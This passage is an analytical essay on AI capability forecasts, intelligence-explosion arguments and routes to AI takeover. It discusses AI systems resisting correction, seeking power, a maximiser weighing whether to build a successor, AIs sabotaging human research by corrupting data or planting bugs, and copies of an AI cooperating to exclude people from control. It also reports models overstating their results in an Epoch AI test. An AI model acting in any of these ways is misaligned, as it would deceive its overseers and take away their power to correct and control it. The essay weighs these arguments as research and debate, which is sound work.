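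### How past forecasts have turned out

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reviewed his earlier view that progress in 2025 might be very fast. He had thought a horizon of eight hours by August was possible, but the best model's horizon was just over two hours. He estimated that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent growth had looked faster, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours and gave an 80% chance that the time horizon would be below 40. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February.

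*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for August 2025 | 8 hours possible | 2.3 hours |
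| AI 2027's curve, for the end of 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success | Probably far less |
| METR's seven-month trend, extended from March 2025 to autumn 2026 | About 7 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| *METR Time Horizons*, for 2026 or 2027 | Slower growth | No slowdown by November 2026 |

Two of the forecasts for 2025 were too high, and forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Greenblatt has made both errors. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

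These few forecasts concern one graph and come from people who read each other's work, so they can't show that trend forecasts are biased in either direction. But they are evidence against the idea that people worried about AI routinely extrapolate too far.

### When to extend a trend

Extending a trend works best over a period short compared with the record behind it. METR's record covers seven years and many doublings, so it is a reasonable guide to the next year. The forecasters who departed from it because they expected a plateau, or a sudden leap in 2025, would have done better using the doubling time of the last few years.

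Uncertainty about the doubling time compounds quickly, though. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 89 to 196 days. In a year it would be between about four working weeks and four working months. In three years it would be between about one and a hundred working years. Nobody has tested an AI on a task that takes a person a hundred years, and it is unclear what such a task would be.

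Trends can also fade gradually. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company was taking closer to two and a half years to double chip density, up from two. Over a decade, density would grow 16-fold at the slower rate instead of 32-fold, so a forecast that missed the change would have been wrong by a factor of two. That is less than the uncertainty in many of METR's individual estimates. Forecasters do better to watch for changes in slope, and adjust the doubling time when the evidence supports it, than to guess at a ceiling they can't infer from the data.

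The trend is a poor guide to abilities that METR doesn't test, such as predicting or manipulating people. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Performance can differ even between closely related technical skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software.

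Direct measurements of social abilities show different patterns of progress. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points in persuasion. Forecasting bots almost caught up with professionals within a year, but it isn't clear whether they are still gaining. No comparable series of measurements tracks how well AI can deceive a wary engineer over several months.

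Progress in software could still make a paperclip maximiser more dangerous without improving its model of people. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and a machine that became good enough at breaking into computers might not need to persuade anyone to let it out.

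## Whether the arguments for catastrophe depend on extrapolation

Predicting when AI will reach some level of ability requires extending a trend, as forecasters do with METR's data, but arguing about what a very capable AI would do does not. The main arguments for catastrophe combine both kinds of claim with a third, that AI will suddenly speed up its own development. A sceptic can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

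### What each argument assumes

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument in the 1960s. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual abilities of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those abilities, so it could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom combined this with his two theses about goals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the combined argument roughly as follows:

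1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, the AI will probably pursue instrumental goals as well.
3. By improving itself repeatedly, it may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it isn't doing what they meant, it will resist correction.
5. By then it will be able to counter anything they try, and might even predict human behaviour very accurately.

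The superior human model that Hanania doubts appears only in the last step, and it depends on the explosion in the third.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the same chain of reasoning presented as a certainty. But the book's title is a conditional claim about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and it could be true whether the builders got there through an intelligence explosion or decades of ordinary engineering.

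Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the argument from conversations with people who worry about AI, and looks for flaws in it. Her version has three premises, none of which includes a date. The first is that superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably be goal-directed. The second is that the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe. The third is that systems with such goals could take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power.

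| Premise | Where it appears | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will arrive within a few years | *AI 2027* and similar forecasts | A trend |
| AI that can design AI will set off an explosion | Good, Bostrom, one version of Grace's third premise | A feedback loop |
| A slightly better brain is enormously more capable | Yudkowsky, an argument that Grace reports | A jump |
| Superhuman AI will be goal-directed | Grace's first premise, assumed by the others | Economic incentives and the effects of training |
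| Its goals will conflict with ours | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, Grace | The difficulty of giving a machine the right goal |
| It will seek resources and resist correction | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, Grace | Instrumental convergence |
| It could overpower humanity | All of them | An explosion, a comparison with other animals, or gradual accumulation |

The three premises about goals do not depend on a trend or an intelligence explosion, though they could fail for other reasons. Grace suggests that customers may prefer systems that do a job predictably to ones that pursue an objective by any means. She also questions whether an AI with almost the right values would be disastrous. Image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave the nose off a face, as a person drawing from memory might, and AI might learn human values as reliably as it has learned faces.

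A written debate in 2021 shows that pessimists don't all rely on trends. Yudkowsky, who considered catastrophe close to certain, argued with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thought it much less likely. Christiano relied on trend lines, and expected AI to transform the economy quickly but fairly smoothly, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky distrusted such curves because people tend to find the relevant trend only afterwards. He expected some system to pull ahead abruptly, as humans had pulled ahead of other primates.

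Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one test. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence about their much larger disagreement.

The objection about extrapolation therefore applies to *AI 2027* more than to Yudkowsky. But his argument is open to a different objection, because a predicted jump that no trend could reveal is also hard to test in advance.

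### How fast a feedback loop runs

Grace points out that technology already helps to improve technology, and that a feedback loop can run at any speed. To make this exact, let I be an AI's intelligence, assuming for the moment that a single number can measure it. Suppose it starts at I = 1 and grows at the rate

dI/dt = I^r

The exponent r measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into progress. With r = 0 there is no feedback and growth is linear. With r = 1, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. For any other r, the solution is

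I = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

| r | Intelligence at t = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 1 | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | Becomes infinite at t = 10 |
| 2 | Already infinite at t = 1 |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so if r is above 1, something outside the equation must eventually stop the growth. How far it gets before then is important. Both sides can agree that AI will help to improve AI and still expect very different futures, because they disagree about r and how long it would stay high.

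Bostrom treats the rate of growth in an AI's intelligence, I, as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If the AI does the work itself, effort is proportional to I. Constant recalcitrance then makes the rate proportional to I, so r is 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, r is 0.5. Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate proportional to I², so r is 2. In the version he works through, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

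The philosopher David Chalmers makes the weaker assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This corresponds to r = 1 if each generation of AI takes equally long to build.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that it would then grow explosively. He gives five reasons:

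1. Explosive growth through several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
3. A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process runs only ten times faster.
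4. Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and packing more of them into a chip makes it harder to power without overheating.
5. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs.

He also uses population growth as a warning against extrapolation. World population grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

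The fifth reason depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR published one the year after his paper appeared. But he is right that more hardware doesn't mean proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

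Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom is more damaging. Chalmers supports his assumption with one example, that a modest difference between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Turing also had contemporaries who may have been more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same.

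Bostrom infers from history that recalcitrance falls. He supposes that capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software, while people put in constant effort. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Thorstad replies that the growth was mostly in hardware, which isn't intelligence, and that the effort wasn't constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going increased 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was rising.

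The sceptics' complaint about extrapolation is justified here. The exponent in Bostrom's most explosive case comes from extending a trend that he misread, even though the case looks like a pure feedback argument.

### Returns to research

Thorstad's second reason doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, points out that progress can accelerate even if each improvement is harder than the last, as long as research capacity grows faster than the difficulty.

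Suppose an AI twice as capable does twice as much research in a month, and each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third 6.75, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows. In the growth equation, the two cases correspond to r of about 1.4 and 0.4.

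In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite estimates that favour the faster case. Across several kinds of software, doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. If this applied to AI research as a whole, improvements in software could speed up further improvements without new hardware.

The estimates are weak evidence for so large a conclusion. They cover computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving program, and the data for the two machine-learning fields span only ten and four years. The survey that collected them reports serious problems with the method in every case. Critics add that improving at one narrow task may be easier than improving general research ability. But the opposite is also possible, since researchers may run out of good ideas sooner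 on a narrow problem such as playing draughts.

The calculation also depends on research capacity rising in step with the AI's ability, which bottlenecks could prevent. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that faster programming speeds up research only to a limited extent. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. AI might speed up the other half too, but only if it got better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

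*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI can come up with new ideas of this kind. The researchers asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models achieved at best only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, and they overstated the results in their write-ups.

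This test covered one invention, and some other human methods might be easier to match. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar pattern on a different problem, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, where the starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. When AI models worked on this without internet access, the best did much better than the rest, but every technique that worked resembled a published one, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

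Many small improvements can sustain a feedback loop without brilliant inventions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Anthropic added that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor unaided, hadn't happened yet.

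El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that AI's growth had shown no sign of the acceleration that Good's argument requires. He pointed out that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has accelerated to roughly twice its earlier speed, mostly because of AI's help, though this is still far from an explosion.

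The argument from METR's finding to an imminent explosion does depend on extrapolation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. But one doubling of speed at one company isn't enough to estimate r. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too, because a single stretch of the curve can't show that the feedback will stay strong through many more doublings.

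### Whether a maximiser would build its own successor

An AI that can build a stronger one might decide not to. Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that a paperclip maximiser would have the same trouble controlling a more powerful AI as people would have controlling the maximiser.

Gans, an economist, uses a model in which the strong take what the weak own. Let f(s) be what a person of strength s owns, and c(s) the cost to the AI of reaching that strength. As long as f(s) is greater than c′(s), the cost of a little more strength, the AI gains by becoming stronger. If that is true at every level of strength, the AI ends up with everything, as in the usual story.

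He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. That AI would be stronger than the maximiser and would take its resources too, leaving nothing for paperclips. The maximiser foresees this and leaves that AI switched off. It can still safely use AIs that only research better ways of making paperclips, and it gets its materials by trading with people.

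Telling the specialist to hand over the power it gains wouldn't solve the problem, because the specialist could never be quite sure that the maximiser had enough. It would keep accumulating more, much as Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its paperclips. But Gans concedes that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. In a later column, he concludes that the greater danger is a person who deliberately builds an AI to seek power.

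Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's two assumptions. Suppose an AI was rewarded in training for making paperclips but learned to value bending metal. It trains a better successor with the same rewards, and the successor learns to value casting metal instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but for the first AI this is a disaster. Copying the goal exactly may not help either, because the two AIs become rivals if each values only the paperclips it makes itself.

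*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) supports this worry mathematically. An agent that optimises imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goal as it modifies itself, whereas one that merely lacks knowledge doesn't drift this way.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it learns to recognise this risk, improve itself and align a successor with its own goals. He expects AIs to learn these in that order, since most people can understand the risk, a few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore understand the risk without being able to improve itself safely, and Salib predicts that progress would pause at that level if the decision were left to AIs.

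AI progress hasn't paused, and models now do much of the work of improving other models. This doesn't refute Salib, because he describes AIs that can do everything an average person can and that act on their own goals. Today's systems mostly do AI research because people ask them to. But if developers can instruct an AI to build its successor, its reluctance may not matter much.

The argument is weakest for the maximiser itself. Yudkowsky's maximiser values a trillion paperclips exactly a million times as much as a million. Suppose it expects to make a million without building a successor, a trillion if it builds one that shares its goal, and none if the successor has a different goal. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance that it shares the maximiser's goal is better than one in a million. Waiting until it can improve those odds might be wiser, but people could replace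 it with a newer model in the meantime, and a maximiser short of time would take risks that most people wouldn't.

Reluctance wouldn't necessarily make an AI harmless either. Salib suggests that AIs afraid of stronger rivals might sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. Such sabotage might protect people from superintelligence, but the AIs would already be acting against their makers.

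### Defeating people who have tools

Even an AI far more intelligent than any individual would face people who pool their knowledge. Grace argues that people owe their power mainly to sharing knowledge and accumulating it over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, didn't drastically shorten it. An AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann shouldn't be able to outdo such an effort alone.

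Like Barak and Edelman, Grace compares an AI agent with people using equally advanced software. An agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage where quick reactions matter, because people lose time moving between their thoughts and a tool. That lost time matters less in a large, slow task such as a scientific project. Employers would also have reason to prefer tools they can check over an agent whose values they can't verify.

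A reader of Grace's essay replied that two AIs would work better together than an AI and a person, because the person would only slow the AI down. Grace guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing the world's knowledge and at coordinating. She also thinks that AI systems with slightly more combined capability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million modern civilisations probably could.

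She also tests the basic case by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that match ours only roughly, can do things no individual can, and seek power. If the argument worked for anything with these traits, corporations should have destroyed us already. Its defenders need to say what makes AI different. One answer is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, report crimes or resign. A company staffed by copies of one AI would lack that protection, and this difference doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend.

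Some arguments try to do without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which replaces Bostrom's superpowers with ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, coordinating, influencing people and using weapons. Thorstad welcomes such attempts but says they need more support. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react. If its abilities are ordinary, someone has to show how they could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't cause either. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it.

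Suppose AI never surpasses skilled professionals and understands people only as well as we do. Bostrom's scenario, in which one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, would then fail, and AI could not manipulate people through superior insight. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional might still be true, but nobody would have built the machine it describes.

The gradual version of Grace's third premise depends less on extrapolation. People could run millions of copies of such an AI, faster than human workers, and put them in charge of factories, laboratories, banks and weapons. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with ours and cooperated better than people do, they might eventually be able to exclude us from control, using ordinary deception and methods that require little understanding of psychology. Grace replies that AI systems may have no wages, property or legal rights,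 in which case the profits and the power go to their owners. The gradual argument requires people to hand over control on a large scale and fail to take it back in time, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or an AI that models people better than they model each other.
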